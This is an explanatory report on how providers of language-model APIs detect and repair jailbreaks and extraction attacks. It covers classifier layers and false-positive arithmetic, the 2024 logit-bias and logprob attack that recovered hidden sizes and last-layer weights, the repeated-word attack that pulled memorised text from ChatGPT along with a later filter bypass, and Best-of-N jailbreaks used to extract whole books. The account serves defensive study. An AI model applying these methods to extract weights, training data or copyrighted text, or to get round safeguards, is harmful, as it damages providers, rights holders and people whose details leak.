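# How providers manage known jailbreaks and model extraction in deployed language model APIs

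## What providers defend, and what they can see and change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a huge body of text. Providers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. Because every request runs on the provider's machines, the provider can record it, refuse it, or change the model that answers it.

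The same arrangement lets anyone with an account probe the model. Outsiders regularly find ways to make a deployed model break its rules (jailbreaks) or to copy something out of it by asking questions (extraction). Providers cannot find all of these methods before release, so they do much of their defence by repairing the product while people are using it.

### Jailbreaks and extraction

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, automated filters, monitoring, and limits on who may use the model. Jailbreaks differ most in how many forbidden requests they work on. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few forbidden answers, while a universal one works across a whole class of forbidden requests, so an attacker can keep using it until a project is complete.

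How much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal is a matter of convention, so a claim of "no universal jailbreak" means little unless the reader knows the threshold. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal when the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, uses the word for success on a majority of target questions in one domain. But its main result, that no tester found a universal jailbreak of the production system, uses a stricter threshold, which requires answers to all eight test questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers did find one attack that answered more than five of the eight, which is a majority.

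Extraction means recovering from a model's answers something the provider did not mean to hand over:

- Parameters. If the API returns precise numerical data along with the text, an attacker can treat the answers as equations and solve for some of the weights.
- Memorised training text. A model can recite passages from its training data, and these may include personal details or copyrighted work.
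- Capabilities. Someone collects answers in bulk and trains another model on them. This is distillation. Developers distil their own models to make cheaper ones; distillation is unauthorised when the provider's terms forbid it.

Stealing weights by intrusion differs from extraction through the API and requires a different defence. The thief breaks into the provider's network and copies the model file without querying the model, and so gets the complete model without any filters. Parameter extraction uses permitted requests and may recover only part of the model. Distillation recovers no weights but produces a second model that behaves somewhat like the first.

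People also use "jailbreak" to mean getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. This exposes only those instructions, not the model's weights or training data. Anthropic does not try to prevent it, and publishes its own system prompts.

### The path of a request

Suppose a company runs a homework app on a provider's model, and a pupil types a question. The app's server sends the question to the API with a secret key that identifies the company's account. The provider first checks whether the key is valid and whether this customer may use the model. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also has customers list in advance the network addresses that may send requests. At this stage, the provider knows which company sent the request but can't tell which pupil is asking, unless the company attaches a separate identifier for each user.

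Next, an input classifier, which is a smaller automated system, reads the prompt and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the request or takes some other measure; otherwise the request goes on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets out this rule for Google's models and adds a refinement, in which a classifier that needs little compute settles the clear cases and passes those with middling scores to a larger language model. Some providers let customers move the threshold. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, applies configurable severity limits to both prompts and answers, and returns an error that identifies the category of the offending content.

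The question now reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse certain requests. Kramár and colleagues hold that current training methods are not robust enough to be enough on their own, which is why they work on monitoring.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question, so the newer Anthropic classifiers check the question and answer together. Finally, the provider logs the exchange. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and they may contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' results.

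Real systems don't always follow this sequence. Some classifiers, including the probes named in the Google study's title, read the model's internal activity while it generates an answer, so checking and answering happen together. The broad layers are still much the same across companies. OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection for its recent models. Anthropic lists the same three, plus access controls, for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

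### What shows only across many requests

A single exchange often contains too little information for a defender to recognize an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. The series is plainly an attack, even though any one attempt might pass for an odd question. Distillation is even harder to detect from a single request, because the questions can be ones that any customer might ask, and the answers contain nothing that an output filter for dangerous content would flag. Defenders can recognize it from volume, repetition and links between accounts.

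So the provider needs to keep traffic for a while, but some customers have zero data retention contracts, which require it to discard prompts and answers once it has processed them. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, on every platform and for most customers with such contracts. Firms in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, and automated systems scan a rolling window of it and send flags to the customer's staff. Eligible customers have zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 until that system is ready.

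OpenAI took a similar approach. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that existing checks for customers with zero data retention looked at each interaction separately, and that a new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff receive an alert's category and severity but none of the content.

Both designs let the provider look across requests again, but they can leave it without the text of the attack. A category and a severity may be enough to justify suspending an account, but the provider can't reproduce a jailbreak from them. If a new technique first appears in this traffic, fixing the weakness may therefore depend on whether a customer is willing to share what it has.

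### Why blocking one prompt does not remove the weakness

In one ordinary kind of software bug, a program copies user input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the input's length, so an attacker can enter too much and corrupt the memory beyond the block. Once a programmer adds the check, no input can exploit that flaw.

A language model learns from examples which requests to refuse, so it has no such line to correct. During training, the developer shows it many requests, rewards it for refusing some of them, and adjusts its weights until most of its responses are right. This creates a boundary between the requests the model will answer and those it will refuse. There are far more possible requests than training examples, so the model will answer some harmful ones. According to CNAS, better data can sharpen the boundary, but no model generalises perfectly and the boundary remains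 exploitable.

A provider that blocks one known prompt may still let through the same request reworded, translated or set in another story. Training the model to refuse these variants as well blocks more of them, but tends to make it refuse more harmless requests too. A separate classifier has the same problem because it also learned what to block from examples, but adding one still helps if it catches attacks that the model misses.

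Jailbreaks and software vulnerabilities differ in degree, since every program has flaws and software patches also fail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Providers can still make jailbreaks harder to find and narrower in effect, and fix them sooner after discovery. Although CNAS writes of fundamental vulnerability, it agrees that defenders can make substantial progress this way.

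### From report to repair

The work on a known weakness falls into six steps: detect, reproduce, rate, mitigate, retest, release.

A provider may learn of a jailbreak from its logs, its own testers, an outside researcher's report or a public post. It then reproduces the attack and tries variants on its own system to learn whether it has found a single prompt that happened to work or a technique that works more widely. Running the same request on other companies' models is also useful, and CNAS recommends this step to the US government. If weaker models give the same answer without a jailbreak, the jailbreak's capability gain (what it gives an attacker beyond what other tools already give) is small. Capability gain is one input to the severity rating, which the provider uses to decide what to repair first. Companies have begun to propose common scores for these ratings.

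After mitigating an attack, providers have to retest the system to check whether the attack and its variants now fail, and how many ordinary requests fail with them. They can then release the fix to everyone at once, or to a few users first and widen access as checks succeed. They have to repeat this process because people will attack the repaired version as well.

For the mitigation itself a provider has six kinds of change to choose from, here roughly in order of speed, except for the last:

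1. Account action. The provider warns, suspends or bans a customer. For GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email when an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, and stops its access if they continue, usually after seven days. With its cybersecurity models the customer's set-up matters: if the customer labels its end users individually, OpenAI can suspend the one responsible, and otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. Account action stops a person and leaves the technique available to everyone else.
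2. API setting. The provider removes an option, reduces the detail an answer contains, or caps the number of requests. Changes to the system prompt are about as quick. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that trigger extra instructions to the model in the middle of a conversation, for example when a user seems to be after spam or malware.
3. Classifier threshold. This is a change to one number, with no training. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds so that they block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin; a jailbreak that gets only as far as this band has won the attacker very little.
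4. Retrained classifier. The provider gathers examples of the new attack, trains on them and tests the result. Classifiers are separate from the model, so the model's other abilities stay as they were. Retraining can also serve to loosen a safeguard: after launch, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifiers so that they block many fewer benign requests.
5. Retrained model. This alters refusal at its source, for instance by correcting the reward model, the automated scorer that guides training. It is slow because the provider must then test everything else the model does. It also reaches customers unevenly. Many of them tie their software to a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of a model, and an old snapshot keeps its weakness until the provider retires it.
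6. Withdrawal. The provider takes the model off sale. This can happen within hours, as when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026 after a US export order, and it comes last because of what it costs every legitimate customer.

### How much a flag is worth

Classifiers do most of the routine work in this scheme, and their figures are easy to misread. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.05%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 harmless ones. A day's traffic then looks like this:

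| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

Of roughly 5,095 flags, 95 are correct, or just under 2%. In general, if *p* is the harmful share of traffic, *r* the share of harmful requests caught and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, *f* has the most effect on this share. Cutting false positives tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.005%, would raise it to about 16%, while raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would hardly change it.

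The harmful share here is an assumption, but the false positive rate is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month-long trial on live traffic. That figure includes correct flags, so it is best read as an upper limit on the false positive rate.

For automatic blocking, 2% is tolerable, because about 1 harmless request in 2,000 is blocked and the sender can rephrase it or use a weaker model. But a security engineer or a virologist may trigger the filter every day, while most pupils doing homework never will.

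A provider that automatically closed an account on the first flag would be wrong about 98 times in 100. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* accordingly tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that they broke the rules. Repeated flags are better evidence. At the rates above, a harmless account that sends 1,000 requests a day would raise a false flag every other day, while someone who sent 200 plainly harmful prompts would raise about 190. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they are not. A penetration tester, whose job is to attack systems with their owners' permission, sends the same kind of borderline request all week and is flagged at roughly an attacker's rate.

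Human reviewers can confirm real misuse and clear the false alarms, but reviewing every flag is expensive. If each of the 5,095 flags took five minutes, a day's flags would need about 425 hours of work, or 53 people on eight-hour shifts, and nearly all of that time would go to harmless material. A provider would do better to let the automated system do the blocking and save reviewers for severe categories and accounts with a pattern of flags.

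All of this also assumes that the classifier performs in use as it did in testing. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) points out that a threshold chosen on test data does not guarantee the false positive rate after deployment. In a trial on email in which 2% of messages were harmful, its more careful way of setting the threshold spared reviewers 25 false alarms per 10,000 messages (95% confidence interval 10 to 43). Even that method's guarantee holds only while live traffic resembles the data used to set the threshold, and people looking for jailbreaks are trying to send something the test data did not contain.

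The other 5 harmful requests got through. An attacker who notices that a prompt worked can send it again, and the catch rate for that prompt may be close to zero instead of 95%. Reviewers will not see it among the flagged requests, so the provider has to find it in the logs or hear of it from someone else.

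## Model parameters recovered through an API option

In December 2023 a group of researchers told OpenAI, Google and several other companies that customers could work out some of a model's weights from the answers its API returned. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack, and a blog post of the same title gives its history. The researchers had found the method in 2020 but saw a use for it only in October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT. Google changed its API after a standard 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers then published. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI.

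### How scores reveal a model's size

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to 1. APIs that show scores usually report the logarithms of these probabilities, or logprobs. At any one step, the logprobs differ from the logits by the same constant for every token, so the ranking of tokens and the gaps between their scores are the same in both.

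The model computes the logits from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector **h**, which holds what it has computed about the text so far. The length of **h** (the hidden size, or width) is typically a few thousand. The last layer multiplies **h** by a matrix **W** that has one row per token, which gives the logits **z** = **Wh**. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 4,096 therefore produces 100,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers.

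Now take a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of 2. Here are its logits for three different prompts:

| Token | Row of **W** | Output A, **h** = (1, 2) | Output B, **h** = (3, 1) | Output C, **h** = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

An outsider sees only the scores in the three output columns. In every row, C equals 2A + B. The outsider can find the multipliers 2 and 1 from the first two tokens, then predict C's scores for the other three. This works because every output of this model is a combination of A and B, which reveals that the hidden size is 2. If the hidden size were 3, a third output normally could not be predicted from the first two, but a fourth could be predicted from the first three.

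On a real model, the outsider collects outputs until new ones add no further dimensions. Rounding errors make the fit inexact, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in how much each additional dimension contributed. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

The same outputs also reveal **W**, but only up to a reversible mixing of its columns. Any such mixing leaves the scores unchanged if the hidden vectors change to match, so an attacker can't tell from the scores which version the model uses. For example, doubling every entry of **W** and halving every hidden vector gives the same scores.

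### What the researchers recovered

OpenAI gave permission in advance for tests on five models that it offered on 1 January 2024. Carlini and colleagues report these results and query costs:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
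| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The other three models were already being retired, so publishing their sizes did no harm. According to one sentence in the paper, the layer attack worked on all five models, but the cost table marks it as not carried out on the last three listed, to protect the weights. The abstract's figure of under $2,000 for "gpt-3.5-turbo" matches the instruct version; the estimate for the chat version is four times as high. The paper gives no figures for Google's PaLM 2, which had the same weakness, because the researchers had advance permission only for OpenAI's models. They deleted the data afterwards.

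Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the weakness independently. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, weeks before OpenAI's change, for less than $1,000. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion for each token, though its total could be much larger.

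### Why a change of settings was the repair

The weakness comes from the shape of the last layer, which is the same in every model whose hidden vector is much smaller than its vocabulary, so retraining the model would not have helped. But to measure the hidden size, an outsider needs scores for at least that many tokens, and no API the researchers knew of returned scores for the whole vocabulary.

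Two options, logprobs and logit bias, together made up for this. Logprobs returned the log probabilities of the few highest-scoring tokens, five in OpenAI's case. Logit bias let a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which could bring a token into the top five that would otherwise fall outside it. A customer who used both in one request could read the score of any token in the vocabulary, a few at a time.

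OpenAI and Google both limited requests that combine logit bias with logprobs. According to the researchers' blog post, Anthropic had never offered logit bias and so was not vulnerable. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining logprobs with an option that repeated the prompt in the answer.

The new restriction needed no training and left each option usable alone, but it only made the attack more expensive and did not prevent it. An attacker with logit bias and no logprobs can still learn about the scores indirectly, by seeing which token ranks highest. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both options makes the attack about ten times cheaper. By that estimate, extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost $20,000 instead of $2,000, which a rival company could easily afford.

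A surcharge would work the same way. Recovering that layer is estimated to take up to 400 million queries, so an extra hundredth of a cent per request would add as much as $40,000 to the attacker's bill. A customer who sends 10,000 such requests a month would pay one dollar more.

Finlayson and colleagues doubted that cost would protect a provider for long, because the first attacker to pay for mapping the space in which a model's outputs lie could publish the map. Anyone with the map can work out a full output from a small part of that output, just as the first two tokens in the toy example gave the other three. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that each full output takes about 800 API calls with the map and 25,000 without it.

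Removing logit bias would have stopped both groups' attacks, but developers use it to ban unwanted words, to keep output in a required format and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Carlini and colleagues suggested offering a list of banned tokens instead, which would still let developers ban words and, to some extent, control format. They also considered a cap on biased queries per prompt. Because an attacker can open several accounts, the provider would have to pool queries from all its customers to enforce the cap, which creates a privacy problem. The cap would also have to be unrelated to the model's true width, or it would reveal the width.

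Noise is harder to get right, because if the provider adds fresh random noise to the scores each time, an attacker can repeat the query and average the answers. After 40 repeats, the noise shrinks to about a sixth. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, found that fresh noise stopped working after about that many repeats. They propose computing the noise from the hidden vector with a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise and averaging doesn't remove it. In their experiments, a version of this withstood every attack they tried while keeping output quality high. However, customers still receive slightly inaccurate scores, and the noise also affects the text because the model picks its tokens from the noisy scores.

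Showing fewer scores does less to stop someone from copying a model's behaviour. According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), when an API reports exact probabilities for its top tokens, the remaining uncertainty is the total probability of the tokens it leaves out. If the top five tokens hold 98% of the probability, two models that agree on those five can differ by at most 2 percentage points over the rest of the vocabulary. A short list can therefore reveal nearly all of the probability distribution even when it leaves out most of the vocabulary.

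### One layer is not the model

If Finlayson's guesses are right, the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo has about 410 million parameters (4,096 × 100,000). That would be about 6% of a 7-billion-parameter model, and less of a larger one. The layer cannot generate text without the hidden vectors that the other layers compute. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of recovering it and no obvious way to recover the next layer down. The layers below apply nonlinear functions, so the simple mixtures in the toy example no longer apply.

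Later work suggests that recovering more of the model would be hard. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer. The hidden vectors then lie on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid would remove about half of the unknown numbers in **W**'s ambiguity. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) put the cost of the queries at over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. They fitted the ellipsoid for a model with 1 million parameters. For one with 70 billion, they extrapolated to thousands of years of computing, but caution that this is only a rough intuition. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that outputs can reveal a narrow nonlinear layer under the last one, which is a detail of the model's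 design and far less than its weights.

Outsiders can still roughly estimate a model's size without the old combination of options. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only the logprob of each token the model produced and its response time. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, they estimated the hidden size with an average error of 23%, and got it exactly right four times. For models above 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and the total parameter count were off by about 53% on average. A typical run took 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times the cost of the 2024 attack. At $3 per million tokens, that is $1.2 million. They did not test the method on any commercial model, where response times depend on hardware and traffic that the attacker can't see.

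I would not expect anyone to pay that.

Ellis and colleagues also describe a cheaper method that needs no scores and that no API setting prevents. It involves asking the model obscure factual questions and estimating its size from how many it gets right, since storing more facts takes more parameters.

The two groups of 2024 disagreed about what providers should do. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability and delayed publication until the fixes were in place. Finlayson and colleagues saw no need for providers to change their APIs, because knowing a model's width does not help a competitor build a better one. OpenAI's request to withhold two numbers suggests that it considered secrecy more important than Finlayson and colleagues did. Even so, a competitor gains far more by training its own model on the target model's answers, which requires neither API option. The 2024 attack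 remains important because it proved that outsiders can recover exact parameters from a commercial model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, still cites it for that.

### What customers can no longer check

Scores also let customers find out whether a provider has changed a model. Finlayson and colleagues compared outputs from successive training stages of a small open model and found that each output fitted only the space of the stage that produced it. They based a test on this result. If the scores change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes as well, the provider has retrained the last layer too. The test needs full outputs, so OpenAI and Google also made it more expensive when they limited the combination of options.

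A cruder check still works on any API that returns a few logprobs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a single letter, requests one token back, and tests whether the average logprobs have changed since the last check. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that examine the text of answers. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers ran it on 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found, for example, nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at one host, Fireworks. It cannot distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or software, but it could alert a customer that a supposedly fixed snapshot had changed, including when the provider had quietly patched a jailbreak.

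However, scores can expose information that a customer wants to keep private. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses them to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as system prompts.

Only some APIs now return log probabilities (logprobs). Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, but Chauvin and colleagues queried the endpoints themselves and also got logprobs from every available xAI model. Of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% returned between 5 and 20 logprobs, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models.

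Reasoning models, which generate working before they answer, mostly don't return logprobs. A March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the API's error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." On Microsoft's Azure, OpenAI's reasoning models support neither logprobs nor logit bias. In January 2026, however, a developer reported in another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that both models returned logprobs with reasoning switched off, but not when he also required the answer to follow a fixed format. The evidence for Google is older. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer shows the Gemini API refusing a request for logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

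It is unclear whether providers tightened access for security reasons. Ellis and colleagues say the change was "perhaps in response" to the 2024 attacks, and OpenAI's error message doesn't include a reason. The developer who reported the problem with GPT-5.1 and 5.2 wanted logprobs to measure the model's confidence in the labels it assigned.

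## Memorised text extracted from production models

OpenAI and Google could restrict access to the numbers that parameter extraction depended on because few customers use them. Recovering training text requires only the text of the model's answers, which providers can't restrict in the same way because customers pay for it.

During training, a language model memorises some passages, meaning that, given the right start, it is most likely to produce the original wording. This happens most with passages that occur many times in the training data. Engineers cannot delete these passages as they would a separate file, because the weights that reproduce them are also used for everything else the model does.

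### What ChatGPT gave out in 2023

In July 2023, while working on an unrelated attack, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that when a prompt made ChatGPT repeat a word many times, it broke off after a few hundred repetitions and produced other text, often nonsense. Three weeks later his team found that some of this text exactly matched text in The Pile, a public collection of training data.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that $200 of queries to gpt-3.5-turbo yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, each at least 50 tokens (roughly 38 words) long. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. The model also output paragraphs from novels, whole poems, program code and people's contact details. The researchers examined 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal information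 in 16.9% of them.

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers needed another way to distinguish memorised text from newly generated text. They combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of text, built a searchable index of it, and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. They chose this threshold after checking news articles newer than the datasets, where they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubling that length to be safe.

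The count is a minimum because the team's index missed some text that is on the web. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, while the index contained only 70. The total that ChatGPT had memorised is much less certain. A statistical estimate gave at least 1.5 million passages, but the researchers considered it poor and thought that hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, was more likely. The larger figure assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at about the same rate as GPT-Neo 6B, a small open model.

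Engineers at Dropbox found in April 2023 that long repetitions made OpenAI's models ignore their instructions, but they mistook the resulting text for hallucination. An outsider can identify memorised text only by comparing it with a copy of the source. OpenAI could have checked the text against its training data, but Nasr's team knew of nobody who had noticed the leak before them.

### A filter and its gap

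The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, after the usual 90-day disclosure period. In the paper, they thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the problem. OpenAI made no public statement at first, according to CPO Magazine. However, the API began to reject prompts that repeated a single token too often, and ChatGPT showed users a warning that such requests might break its rules. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* pointed out that the terms prohibited automated data extraction but did not mention repetition.

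OpenAI's filter was modelled too closely on the published attack and did not check for longer repeated phrases. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe how they and their colleagues at Dropbox used such phrases to bypass it in January 2024. GPT-3.5 responded with more than 100 tokens from a software manual. GPT-4, which the first team had not tested this way, reproduced a passage from Genesis almost exactly. Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI's filter covered longer phrases too.

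The new filter took only five days, but it detected just one more way of requesting the text, which the model could still reproduce.

Nasr's team had warned of this in a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), which distinguishes a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, a particular attack that uses it. Suppose a website inserts visitors' input directly into a database command, so that a visitor can type an instruction to delete a table. A firewall that rejects any input containing that instruction blocks the exploit, but the vulnerability remains until a programmer rewrites the site so that it never treats input as a command.

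The exploit against ChatGPT was the repetition prompt, but the underlying vulnerability was that the model had memorised text and a prompt could push it out of its trained chat behaviour. An experiment in the 2023 paper shows how well chat training can hide memorised text. The researchers gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, and it completed 3.5% of them exactly. Given the same openings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the conversational training, completed 75%.

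So a provider that ran this standard test on the chat model alone would have concluded that the model had memorised very little. The researchers recommend testing both the base model, which has not had chat training, and the finished product.

### Whole books in 2025

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer products could still recite long texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, the researchers gave four models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. If a model's first answer was close to the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying any other text from the book.

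Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak called Best-of-N, in which an attacker sends many randomly altered copies of one request until one succeeds. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
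| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

An appendix to the paper gives slightly lower recall for all four, such as 92.3% for Claude.

Near-verbatim recall is the share of a book that the output reproduces in order, in long and almost exact stretches. The researchers calculated it in four steps:

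1. Find the runs of words that the book and the output share exactly.
2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join again across gaps of up to ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words in what remains and divide by the length of the book.

If a model reproduces 300 words of a 1,000-word story with one word changed in the middle, and another 60 words perfectly elsewhere, the long stretch counts as 299 words and the short one as zero, so recall is 29.9%. The method deliberately undercounts because a shorter match might be a coincidence. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and no model could continue it.

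In the main runs, the Harry Potter novel was the only book of which Gemini or Grok reproduced more than 15%. Claude's results ranged from 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* to about 0.1% of *Catch-22*. Claude reproduced four books almost whole, including two still under copyright in the United States (*1984* and the Harry Potter novel).

The figures cannot be used to rank the providers, because the researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that extracted the most text. They explicitly declined to call any model more robust than another. The number of attempts needed for the jailbreak also varied by book. GPT-4.1 usually took many times more attempts than Claude, but about as many for *The Hobbit*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

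The researchers told the affected providers in September 2025 and waited 90 days. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app. When the waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### What each repair can reach

Output matching compares an answer with an index of known texts and stops the answer if too long a passage matches. A provider can add this after release without changing the model. Because the check ignores the prompt, it would work equally well against attacks that use repeated words or phrases and against a plain request to continue a novel, if the index contained the text.

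Google's Gemini has a safeguard against recitation. In early runs by Ahmed and colleagues, the API stopped returning text after a number of requests and instead sent an empty answer with a link to documentation about copyrighted material. They got around the safeguard by changing the wording and settings of their requests.

Even a well-made matcher misses a lot. It cannot catch text that its index lacks, and the nine-terabyte index of 2023 lacked more than half of what a web search found. Personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses are far shorter than 50 tokens, so they need a different kind of filter. Text with slight changes can also evade a matcher. Claude reproduced 141 words of one *Frankenstein* passage in six exact runs, separated by small formatting differences. The runs average under 24 words, so a filter set to 38 identical words could miss the passage. *Probabilistic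 "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, notes that a model can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody can extract word for word.

A stricter setting would catch more of these, but a programmer who asks for a standard software licence needs the exact wording.

Matching each answer separately also hides the scale of the copying. Claude's run on Harry Potter took 480 requests and returned about 160 words each time, and a single answer of that length might pass for a long quotation. A provider could keep a running total of matched text for each account and each book. Every request also carried the conversation so far, so the run used 29 million input tokens to obtain about 118,000 output tokens, a pattern that few ordinary conversations would show in the logs.

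More refusal training would require a new version of the model. The best evidence that refusals help comes from GPT-4.1. In the main runs it always refused before long, and the researchers extracted nothing past the first chapter of any book. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the model sometimes granted a request it had refused minutes earlier. The researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at every chapter and retried after refusals. In an early trial they also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from the ChatGPT website, which they could not reliably do through the API.

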